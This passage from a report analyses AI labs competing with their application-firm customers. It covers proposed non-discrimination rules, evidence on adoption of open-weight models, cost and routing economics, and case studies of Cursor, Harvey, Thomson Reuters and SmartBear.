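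Besanson and Celani (2026) proposed a narrower version in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a policy paper that shares its main title with Besanson's model. Their rules would apply only to companies shown to be gatekeepers. Those companies would have to give outside firms the same service they give themselves, disclose how their assistants choose between tools, and offer similar buyers fair terms. Besanson later added a duty to explain any decision to restrict a more capable model to selected customers.

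Critics of such rules can argue that competition between labs already protects customers, since no lab stays ahead for long. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that each leader may still have a monopoly for the months after a major release, and that a start-up might not survive being cut off then. Their reply is convincing for firms that need the best model, but less so for firms that could manage with the second best, which could also leave most easily.

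The phrase "similarly situated" would cause disputes. Ramzanali and Rajan write that under their rule Anthropic could not have restricted Windsurf's access to Claude. But Anthropic believed a rival lab was about to buy Windsurf, and could have argued that this made Windsurf different from an independent customer. A court might well have rejected that argument, though the sample law does not settle the point.

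Besanson's version avoids some disputes by requiring a measured gap in service, or an unexplained restriction on a stronger model, before the rules apply. But a cut-off can cause harm before a regulator has measured anything. A gap is also hard to measure. Besanson suggests sending identical requests through a lab's own product and its API at the same time of day over several months, but the product usually adds its own instructions, stored results and tools, so the two may differ for legitimate reasons.

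Strict equality could also discourage investment if labs build better systems partly because their own applications profit from them. Besanson therefore recommends tolerating a small gap, perhaps 0.10 to 0.15 on the model's scale, but does not derive that range mathematically. The paper's estimate that current discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95 billion a year is even weaker, because it relies on an assumed loss per user and on the same questionable service gaps.

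Labs might respond to a rule by changing something the rule doesn't cover. In the model by Xu and colleagues, forcing a lab to be fully open can lead it to raise its price, because it no longer expects to keep the customer. A lab that had to serve its rivals equally well might likewise raise the price of access for everyone.

Stronger competition between application firms does not always help users either. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) modelled two firms that adapt the same supplier's AI model. They found that policies to increase price competition between the firms helped consumers only when computing or data preparation was expensive. Otherwise, lower prices left the firms with too little reason to improve their products. The supplier in their analysis has no application of its own, so the result is a reason for caution about competition policy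 in general, but not direct evidence against a non-discrimination rule.

The rules also need to let labs cut off dangerous users. Ramzanali and Rajan intend to allow this, but their draft says that nothing in the law requires a lab to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", when it should say that nothing prevents a lab from doing so. A court would probably accept a genuine safety measure as reasonable discrimination anyway, but a lab might hesitate to suspend a suspicious customer that was also a competitor.

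Besanson addresses safety restrictions on whole models more directly, and proposes presuming such a restriction legitimate if the lab published its reasons, gave access to every organisation with a comparable need, including competitors, and set out the conditions for wider release. Besanson judges that Anthropic met these conditions in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about a dozen partners, including Google and Microsoft.

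## How much work has moved to open-weight models?

Being able to leave a lab protects an application firm only if it has a good alternative. Firms' use of open-weight models grew very quickly in 2026. Estimates of these models' share of AI use range from 19% to 78%, depending on whose requests are counted. Estimates of their share of spending are lower, from 4% to about 25%. Use of closed models also grew, which means that much of the work done with open-weight models is new rather than moved from the labs.

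### What each measure counts

Mozilla reports that 79% of the developers it surveyed with the research firm SlashData use open models, 71% use closed ones, and 50% use both. Nearly two-thirds of those who use open models therefore also use closed ones. Because the survey counts people, a developer who tried an open model for one small feature counts as much as one who runs everything on it.

Token counts come closer to measuring the amount of work. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Over the same period, the weekly total rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion. Closed models' weekly tokens therefore grew about fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion to 55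 trillion, even though their share fell.

Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a similar gateway. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reported that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Flash accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens in July, and Vercel found that DeepSeek's gains at Google's expense came mostly from consumer-facing products such as personal assistants. A few busy apps could therefore explain much of the rise. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* rank models by how many teams use them, and in mid-November five of the top six came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

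*Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens on the gateway Databricks sells to larger companies rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks calculates this share only from models it hosts itself, leaving out requests the gateway forwards to outside suppliers. If many customers reach Claude or GPT that way, the true share is lower than 30.9%.

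The lowest estimate comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which draws on a September survey of about 400 American corporate decision-makers. It puts open models at 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest on both sides.

Ramp, an expense platform, tracks what American businesses pay for. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that four expensive closed model lines (Opus and Fable from Anthropic, Sol and Astra from OpenAI) took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. The other 30.5% includes cheaper closed models, so the open-weight share must be smaller. Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two labs' revenue, so decisions at a few firms could change the totals considerably.

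| Source | What it measures | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Developers who use open models at all, 2026 | 79% | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | Tokens on its marketplace, late November | 78% | About a quarter |
| Vercel | Tokens on its gateway, August | 56% | 14% |
| Databricks | Tokens sent to models it hosts, November | 30.9% | Not given |
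| Menlo Ventures | Tokens used by American enterprises, September | 19% | 4% |
| Kharazian | Payments by Ramp's business customers, October | Not given | Below 30.5% |

Vercel's figures are probably the most relevant to application firms, because its customers build products for other people to use. Menlo's are a better guide to large companies in general. OpenRouter's figures likely overstate the shift, since a firm happy with one lab has little reason to use a marketplace.

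### AT&T

On 27 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the American telecoms company AT&T was running about 40% of its AI workload on open models and planned to reach 70% within a year. *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (이, 2026) summarises the report and adds that AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day.

Other accounts of AT&T's figures don't quite match. Tan (2026), in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, gives 20% for May and 40% by early September. Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* put the share at about 25% of overall AI usage on 12 August, with a long-term expectation of 70% to 80%. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* describes the 40% as a share of employees' queries and gives a target of 60% to 70% in the coming years. AT&T may have gone from 25% to 40% in less than four weeks, but more likely the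 two numbers measure different things.

Every account describes work moving to open-weight models, and it is significant that a company as large and cautious as AT&T is moving this much. But the volume is small. AT&T's 45 billion tokens a day are about 0.1% of what OpenRouter handles. AT&T buys AI for customer service, call transcription and coding, and is not an application firm whose product a lab might copy.

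Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* quotes one sceptic, Renski, who doubts that AT&T's competitors should follow its lead. Renski argues that most telecoms companies succeed through capital and spectrum, not software, and should use whatever AI their existing vendor supplies. In Renski's view, open models are better left to firms that compete on technology, such as banks and online retailers.

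### Why tokens and spending disagree

Open models can process more tokens than closed ones but account for less spending, because each token costs less. 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* that the average price per million tokens in Menlo's data was $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. For every 100 million tokens, firms therefore paid $2.47 for the 19 million from open models (19 × $0.13) and $56.70 for the 81 million from closed models (81 × $0.70). Open models accounted for 4% of the $59.17 total.

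A year earlier, open models had a smaller share of tokens (11%) but a larger share of spending (6%). 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that use of open models grew 22.5 times over the year while their average price fell by a factor of 3.3. Spending on them therefore rose nearly sevenfold. Their share of spending still fell because spending on closed models rose about tenfold, judging by the same spending shares.

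The price gap is wider on the gateways. On OpenRouter, closed models account for nearly three-quarters of spending but about a quarter of tokens, which implies that a closed token costs roughly seven to ten times as much as an open one. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, puts open models at 14% of estimated spending on Vercel in August, which works out to a closed token costing almost eight times as much.

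Token counts also overstate how much work agents do. An agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at each step. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request. Much of an agent's request is text the model has already processed, which suppliers cache and sell at about an eighth of the normal input price. By November agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 54% of spending and 21% of requests.

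Agents that run on their own may make up a smaller share of business use in general than of use on OpenRouter. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because OpenRouter labels an account by how it behaves, and a person may be supervising the agent during office hours.

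Spending, by contrast, can understate the use of open-weight models. A firm that downloads a model pays for computers and staff but pays nothing to the developer, and a record of AI purchases can easily miss those costs.

### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model available to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

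A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

According to Mozilla, the research group Epoch AI found that open models trail closed ones by an average of about four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 1 September the gap was five points on that index, compared with an average of eight. Mozilla itself estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. It has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models, which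 would close the gap if both rates continued.

PYMNTS reports that AT&T has found open models trail closed ones by six to ten months. This is longer than the other estimates, probably because the company has mainly used American open models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma.

The overall scores hide large differences between tasks. In September Mozilla found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, led in building websites and was level with the best closed model on tasks in a computer terminal (88.3 against 88.8). Closed models kept a clear lead in two areas:

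- In expert knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, that means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.
- In finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%.

Model developers ran most of these tests on their own models, and both Anthropic and Moonshot have released stronger models since. If the pattern has lasted, switching to open-weight models could hurt a legal or financial product that reads long documents more than a tool that builds web pages.

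The price gap between open and closed models of similar quality is also smaller than the gap between the averages. Mozilla found that the best open model in September scored three index points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much. An open model also came within two points of Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price. A firm that replaces a strong closed model with a strong open one might therefore save between 40% and 70%, whereas Menlo's averages imply a saving of over 80%. The averages are further apart because firms use small, cheap open models for simple jobs.

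Some closed models are cheap too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that a typical agent task cost about 100 times as much on Claude Opus 5 as on DeepSeek or GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI. Open models can also become more expensive. In August, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

### Third-party hosts and self-hosting

None of these figures shows how much open-weight work runs on firms' own machines. OpenRouter and Vercel pass requests to companies that run the models, and Databricks' share covers models on its own service. When a firm moves a model in-house, that work drops out of all three figures, so the gateways' data would show a fall in open-weight use.

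Indirect evidence suggests that third-party hosts handle a large part of the work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks alone was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That is more than all of OpenRouter handled in late November, and would come to about 1,200 trillion tokens a month. Menlo's estimate for open models in September was about 2,900 trillion a month. If the two figures count the same kind of use, which is uncertain, Fireworks accounts for around 40% of Menlo's total.

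Firms also tend to get help when they customise a model. In Menlo's survey, 10% of AI developers trained open models further on their own data, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner, 观察者网 reports. Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one and used Fireworks for part of that work.

Hardware is one reason. Kimi K3 needs at least eight servers with eight AI chips each, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's findings, and few application firms have 64 such chips to spare. The best model that fits on a single server scores ten index points below the leader, according to Mozilla, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. Many firms can therefore self-host if they accept a weaker model, and self-hosting is most likely to go unnoticed when the model is small.

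Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat system on open-weight models and sends some company data only to models on private infrastructure, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). It still uses closed models for less sensitive tasks.

AT&T's arrangement is harder to classify. Microsoft's *First-of-its-kind telecom AI deployment* describes how AT&T developed an open telecoms model using about 530 chips through a managed Microsoft service. AT&T controls the model but Microsoft runs the machines, so AT&T's 40% can't be read as a figure for self-hosting.

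A model's country of origin is also weak evidence of where users' requests go. Menlo estimates that 89% of American companies' spending on open models goes to Chinese ones, but Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* points out that an American cloud company or host may be running them.

The evidence that firms are adopting open-weight models is much stronger than the evidence that they are self-hosting them. I read the figures as suggesting that most open-weight use runs through hosting companies. That would be wrong if small in-house models turned out to be very common, but it is probably true for large models.

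### Why fewer open models reach production

Developers start projects with open models more often than they finish them. Mozilla found that open models reach production, meaning live use in a product or business, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The developers named these obstacles:

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
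| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

With 1,411 respondents, the margin of error is at least two percentage points either way, so the true order of the top few could easily be different. Quality ranks well down the list, which suggests that better open models alone won't remove the shortfall.

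Mozilla concludes that the problem is tooling rather than budget, although cost is the most common complaint. At larger companies, closed models' shortfall in production disappears while open models' shortfall stays the same, so a bigger budget doesn't seem to help. A separate comparison found that developers who had given up on open models complained about cost and compliance about as often as those who kept using them, but complained more about operating the models. Most users may tolerate the cost, and those who quit may do so because of trouble with hosting and updates.

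A firm that runs its own model keeps its data in-house, but it also has to provide the security certificates and health-privacy arrangements that labs include with their models. Tanium, a cybersecurity company, had to choose a model, decide how to host it and test it thoroughly, and it was unsure whether its customers would accept a Chinese model (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*).

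Self-hosting takes more maintenance because new models replace old ones so quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. A customer of a lab or host can usually switch models by changing a setting, but to keep up, a firm that hosts its own has to download the new model, check that it fits the hardware and repeat its tests.

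These obstacles apply mostly to self-hosting, which helps explain why a firm might adopt an open-weight model but pay a third-party host to run it.

### Routing between models

Many firms use both open and closed models, routing each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. A router may follow fixed rules, such as sending all summarization requests to an open model, or use a small model to estimate how hard each request is. It may also try a cheaper model first and send the request to a frontier model if the answer fails a check.

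Suppose a firm has 1,000 requests that would cost 50 cents each on a frontier model and six cents each on an open one. Its router sends 700 to the open model, which fails on 70, and the frontier model redoes those.

| | Requests handled | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | 700 | $42 |
| Frontier model | 300 + 70 = 370 | $185 |
| Total with routing | 1,070 | $227 |
| Frontier model for everything | 1,000 | $500 |

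In this hypothetical case, routing cuts the bill by 55%. The open model handles 65% of the requests but accounts for 19% of the spending, which is similar to the pattern on the gateways.

AT&T reported a similar saving. After it began using the router LiteLLM, the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56% while quality fell by 2%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. The 56% is a best case, and AT&T measured the results itself. The 2% loss of quality could also matter a lot if the errors are concentrated in a few important tasks.

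Routing is difficult because the router has to judge a request before anyone knows how hard it is. A short question about a contract may require reading 200 pages carefully, while a long request to reformat a table may be trivial. Routing works best where the firm can check the answer automatically, for example by running code the model wrote. Databricks now sells a router that picks a model for each coding task.

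Vercel found that in May 2026 most apps with over a million requests on its gateway used eleven or more models. A firm with such an app can move work back to a lab as easily as away from it, for instance when the lab releases a better model or lowers its prices. In the example, the lab loses 63% of both its requests and its revenue, because every request to its model costs the same. If the hard requests that stay with the lab are longer than average, it would lose a smaller share of its revenue than of its requests.

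## Are firms moving because the labs compete with them?

Some firms say they are trying open-weight models partly because the labs compete with them. They usually cite cost too, and most of them still buy from the labs. Four companies have publicly explained their decisions in some detail.

| Firm | Open-weight model | Who runs it | Work that stays with a lab | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
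| Cursor | Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, from March 2026 | Third-party hosts such as Fireworks | Requests from users who pick a lab's model | Coding performance, lower cost and, reportedly, Claude's success |
| Harvey | Tenet, built on Kimi K3, in preview since August 2026 | Trained with Fireworks, production host not named | The hardest legal tasks | Performance, cost, ownership, labs as future competitors |
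| Thomson Reuters | Thomson, built on Alibaba's Qwen, from August 2026 | Host not named | Most of its legal assistant | Cost, control |
| SmartBear | None yet, still testing in August 2026 | Not decided | All of it so far | Cost, speed, risk of a rival product |

### Cursor

Cursor released its first Composer model in October 2025, eight months after Claude Code appeared. When a user of the discussion site Hacker News asked whether Composer was an adapted open-weight model, a Cursor researcher avoided the question (Willison, 2025).

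On 5 January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told an emergency staff meeting that the company needed to build its own AI model, according to The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings and build its own AI*. The article, which relies on employees' accounts, links the decision to Claude's momentum and Cursor's dependence on Anthropic. It is the best evidence that competition influenced Cursor. But Cursor already had its own model, Composer, by then, so the meeting must have stepped up existing work.

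Composer 2 followed in March. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team compared possible base models on their programming knowledge, their ability to predict Cursor's own code and keep track of changing information, and how efficiently they ran. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of code, then on simulated editing sessions that rewarded good solutions. The report emphasises performance and a lower cost than the labs' API prices. It doesn't discuss Anthropic as a rival, but a technical report is an unlikely place for that discussion, so the omission is little evidence about whether competition influenced the choice.

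Cursor did not mention Moonshot's Kimi model when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after users found traces of Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under a commercial partnership. Cursor therefore gained control over its model without running all the machines itself.

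Cursor also kept selling Claude, which its model menu still offers beside Composer. In an interview that Anthropic published, Truell called three successive Claude models big improvements and said that each release made new things possible in Cursor's product, though a customer is unlikely to criticise its supplier in such an interview.

According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceX instead of starting from open weights, and is using ten to twenty times as much computing power as it did for its earlier models. For Cursor, building on open-weight models was a step toward developing large models itself. Few other application firms could do the same, because few have an owner with SpaceX's computing power.

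### Harvey

Harvey used to divide its law-firm customers' work among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 it introduced Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it had trained over two months on invented legal cases, using about 150 AI chips.

Harvey gives performance and cost as its main findings, and says it wants law firms to be able to "own their intelligence". But *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (新智元, 2026) quotes Harvey co-founder Gabe Pereyra, in Chinese, as describing the model companies as future competitors instead of suppliers. The article adds that OpenAI had hired the founder of Ironclad, a contract-management company, to lead its legal business.

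Harvey also had an urgent financial problem. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June. Harvey had been spending about 50 cents to deliver each dollar of revenue, and by June it was spending $1.50. Customers began using Harvey's agents much more after a March update, and the company says its token use rose twentyfold during the year. The margin figures come from an unnamed source, and Harvey declined to comment on them.

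A company losing 50 cents on every dollar of sales has to cut its model bill whether or not its suppliers sell legal software. The labs' entry into that market gave Harvey another reason to build its own model, but the timing suggests that cost made doing so urgent.

Constantin reports that margins turned positive after Harvey released Tenet and made other changes to how it used AI. Tenet probably contributed less to this than the timing suggests. Harvey called it a research preview and said it was still trying to get enough computing power to put the work into production. A model few customers were using could not have saved much money, so the other changes, which Constantin does not describe, may have mattered more.

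Tenet is also not the first choice for every task. Pereyra said that Harvey sends each task to whichever model suits it and that Tenet is an additional option, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Tenet came second in Harvey's own tests on its main legal benchmark, which is consistent with the claim.

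Open-weight models had a clearer advantage in high-volume work. Harvey trained another one, GLM-5.2, to fill in tables of facts from as many as 10,000 documents. Its answers and citations were better than those of the strongest competing models, and each table cell cost about a tenth as much.

### Thomson Reuters and SmartBear

Thomson Reuters launched its own model, Thomson, in the same month as Tenet. *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (LawNext, 2026) reports that Thomson is the default model for only one feature of CoCounsel, the company's assistant for lawyers. The feature extracts answers from large sets of documents, and a customer's administrator can switch it to another model. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this extraction work previously ran on Claude.

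Thomson Reuters expanded its partnership with Anthropic in May, and its CoCounsel product still relies mostly on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. The company had good reason to distrust Anthropic, whose legal plugins had knocked down its share price in February, but its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, gave cost as one of the main reasons for building a model. He compared using the labs' models to renting a house, which builds no equity.

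The dates also suggest that competition was not the original cause. Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson* traces the decision to 2024, when the company bought the AI research firm Safe Sign Technologies. Anthropic's legal plugins came out about two years later, so they could not have started the project, though they may have made Thomson Reuters more determined.

SmartBear, which makes tools for software teams, had not moved any work to open-weight models when Kulp interviewed its head of AI, Fitz Nowlan, in August. Nowlan found them attractive because they were cheaper, could respond faster, and avoided the risk that a lab would launch a competing product. SmartBear had spent a year and a half finding out what AI could do, without worrying much about the cost. It now had features worth keeping and wanted to know whether it could "deliver this value for less".

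Nowlan said SmartBear would start sending some prompts to an open-weight model if the benefits outweighed the costs. SmartBear takes into account that a lab might release a rival product, but it would apparently stay with its current suppliers if switching saved no money.

### The founders' reaction to Claude Design

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that start-up founders were turning to open-weight models after Anthropic launched Claude Design. One summary of the article, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), describes founders, software executives and researchers who had already moved budgets to cheaper open-weight models. In another, Antipov writes that some start-ups had begun to look at such models. Neither summary names or counts start-ups that switched because of Claude Design.

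In the replies Antipov reports, Anthropic addressed other complaints. It said it needed its restrictions to protect its models and to stop foreign adversaries from using them dangerously. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and regarded those without dangerous abilities as a public good.

The founders had several grievances, so it is hard to isolate the effect of Claude Design. Fable 5's hidden restrictions and 30-day data retention had also caused resentment, and some critics thought Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of open models to weaken its rivals. Vishal Misra, an engineering professor at Columbia University, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to gain influence over regulation. Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto replied that many specialists share the company's concern, because nobody can recall a powerful model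 once its developer has published the weights.

The article is useful evidence that a launch in one market can worry firms in others, since the founders feared that Anthropic would try to take their customers next. It can't show how common that reaction was. A journalist writing about a backlash naturally looks for angry people, and a founder planning to cut costs may prefer to blame a supplier's conduct.

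### When a cost problem is a competition problem

Cost and competition overlap as reasons for moving because a lab can charge its application customers more than it charges its own users. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* reports Cursor's estimate that a programmer on Anthropic's $200-a-month Claude Code plan could use about $5,000 worth of computing in a month. Cursor could not match that price while paying Anthropic for every token. If Cursor said in a survey that it built its Composer model to save money, its answer would be true but would leave out competition.

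The estimate comes from a competitor, describes a very heavy user, and predates much of Anthropic's move towards charging by usage. But even a much smaller subsidy would have been a serious problem for Cursor.

Harvey's bill, by contrast, rose because its customers used far more tokens, and it would have risen in the same way if OpenAI and Anthropic had sold no legal products. Two firms can therefore both cite cost as their reason for moving, even if only one of them would have been satisfied with a supplier that didn't compete with it.

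Businesses are clearly very sensitive to price in general. Nolan cites figures from Ramp showing that Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. Most bought Anthropic's cheaper models. They can't have done this to avoid a competitor, since Anthropic received the money and the requests either way. Fable's retention rule may have put some off, but Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

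Ramp's data also show no broad move away from Anthropic after it launched Claude Design. In July, three months after the launch, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%. The share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models grew from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Most of the businesses in Ramp's data don't sell AI applications, so a few hundred worried start-ups could easily leave without visibly changing the totals.

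### Better models and tighter control of data

Improvements in open-weight models explain part of the timing. Kharazian told Kulp that adoption jumps when a new Chinese model attracts attention, as it did with DeepSeek in early 2025 and later with Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters replaced the open model underlying Thomson about half a dozen times as better ones appeared. Moonshot had just released K3 when founders told The Wall Street Journal in July that they were considering open models, and K3 would have interested them even if Anthropic had never launched Claude Design.

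Competition from a lab and the release of a good open model can also both contribute to a firm's move. A firm that has distrusted its supplier for a year may leave only when an adequate replacement arrives. The release of K3 would then explain the timing of a move that the firm already wanted to make because of competition.

Control of data similarly covers more than one motive. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that the businesses most interested in open models are those in regulated industries such as finance and health care, which need to keep data on their own systems, and those with enough traffic that cost has become important. Both would have these reasons even if their supplier didn't compete with them. But Nolan also lists assurance that a company's data won't help train a competing product, which is partly a concern about competition. On a questionnaire, a hospital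 that keeps patient records in-house and a design company that hides its prompts from Anthropic would both choose "data control" as a reason.

### Fear of losing a model

Customers can lose access to a closed model overnight. A US government order on 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier, and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order covered even its own foreign employees.

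Amazon researchers had prompted the order by using Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic argued that their method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Outsiders could not easily judge the dispute because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes.

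The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Customers got back a slightly changed model, since Anthropic now blocked some cybersecurity requests and sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

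Few products are likely to have depended on a model that was three days old, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The greater effect was probably that application firms now had to plan for the possibility that a supplier would be legally barred from serving them, even if it wanted to. A downloaded model offers protection against that.

This fear is separate from the fear of competition. The order cut off every customer of the two models, including those in markets Anthropic had no interest in, and moving to another American lab would not remove the risk. The order did not start the shift to open models. It was issued on 12 June, and Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the week before all came from Chinese companies. Firms had not had time to rebuild their products in response to the order.

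Labs' decisions to withdraw their models are more closely connected with competition. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, which has a commercial interest in the matter, spent July warning European companies about dependence on closed models, using Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf as an example. When OpenAI moved to withdraw from Cursor in August, IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that access to models had become a means of competing. OpenAI instead cited its distrust of Elon Musk's companies, and said it had only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. If that figure is accurate, a firm with several suppliers may lose little when one withdraws. Cursor had already been building its own models for ten months, so OpenAI's move can't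 explain why it began.

Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development also unsettled some of their start-up customers. A firm worried about a slowdown wants a supplier whose models will keep improving, whether or not that supplier sells applications.

Open weights don't remove every outside threat. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once their annual revenue passes $20 million. Harvey takes in more than $350 million a year, though it is unclear whether its legal product counts as such a service. Senator Tom Cotton has raised security concerns about American firms that use Chinese models, naming Cursor among them. *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Matt Kraning, a partner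 at Menlo Ventures, thinks building an in-house model often gives only an imitation of independence. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the licence terms partly support his argument.

### How the record compares with earlier platforms

The experience of app developers, retailers and banks' clients suggested that firms would move only part of their business away from a supplier that competes with them, and that firms with several suppliers would move first. Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters fit both predictions, since all three used more than one closed model before building their own and none has stopped using Claude. Smartsheet, which makes software for managing work, is earlier in the process. Its chief executive told Kulp that it uses mostly Anthropic and Amazon models while it explores open ones as protection against unpredictable token prices.

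The published cases are a weak test of the second prediction, however, because large AI application firms commonly use several models and journalists write mostly about large firms. To confirm the prediction, one would need to know how often similar firms with a single supplier moved, and the published cases include too few such firms.

Coding firms also seem to have moved before legal ones, as expected. Cursor released Composer in October 2025, and Harvey and Thomson Reuters launched their models the following August. Harvey's choice is more surprising, because a legal firm worried about Anthropic could have sent more work to Google. By 2026 Harvey may have thought that any lab could enter its market. It may also have found that no lab's model was cheap enough.

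The work that firms move first favours the cost explanation. Thomson Reuters began with high-volume document review, and Harvey's largest savings were in similar work. SmartBear is considering moving routine steps in which a model chooses a software tool. A firm that mainly feared a lab would learn its business should first move the requests that reveal most about its product, and those are probably the difficult ones that Harvey still sends to Opus. Walmart, by contrast, was most anxious to keep its sensitive data off Amazon's cloud.

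Even among the firms that adopted open weights, most have not self-hosted in the strict sense. Fireworks provided much of the computing system that Cursor and Harvey used to train their models. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* says this saved Cursor from building part of that system itself.

### A test that could isolate competition

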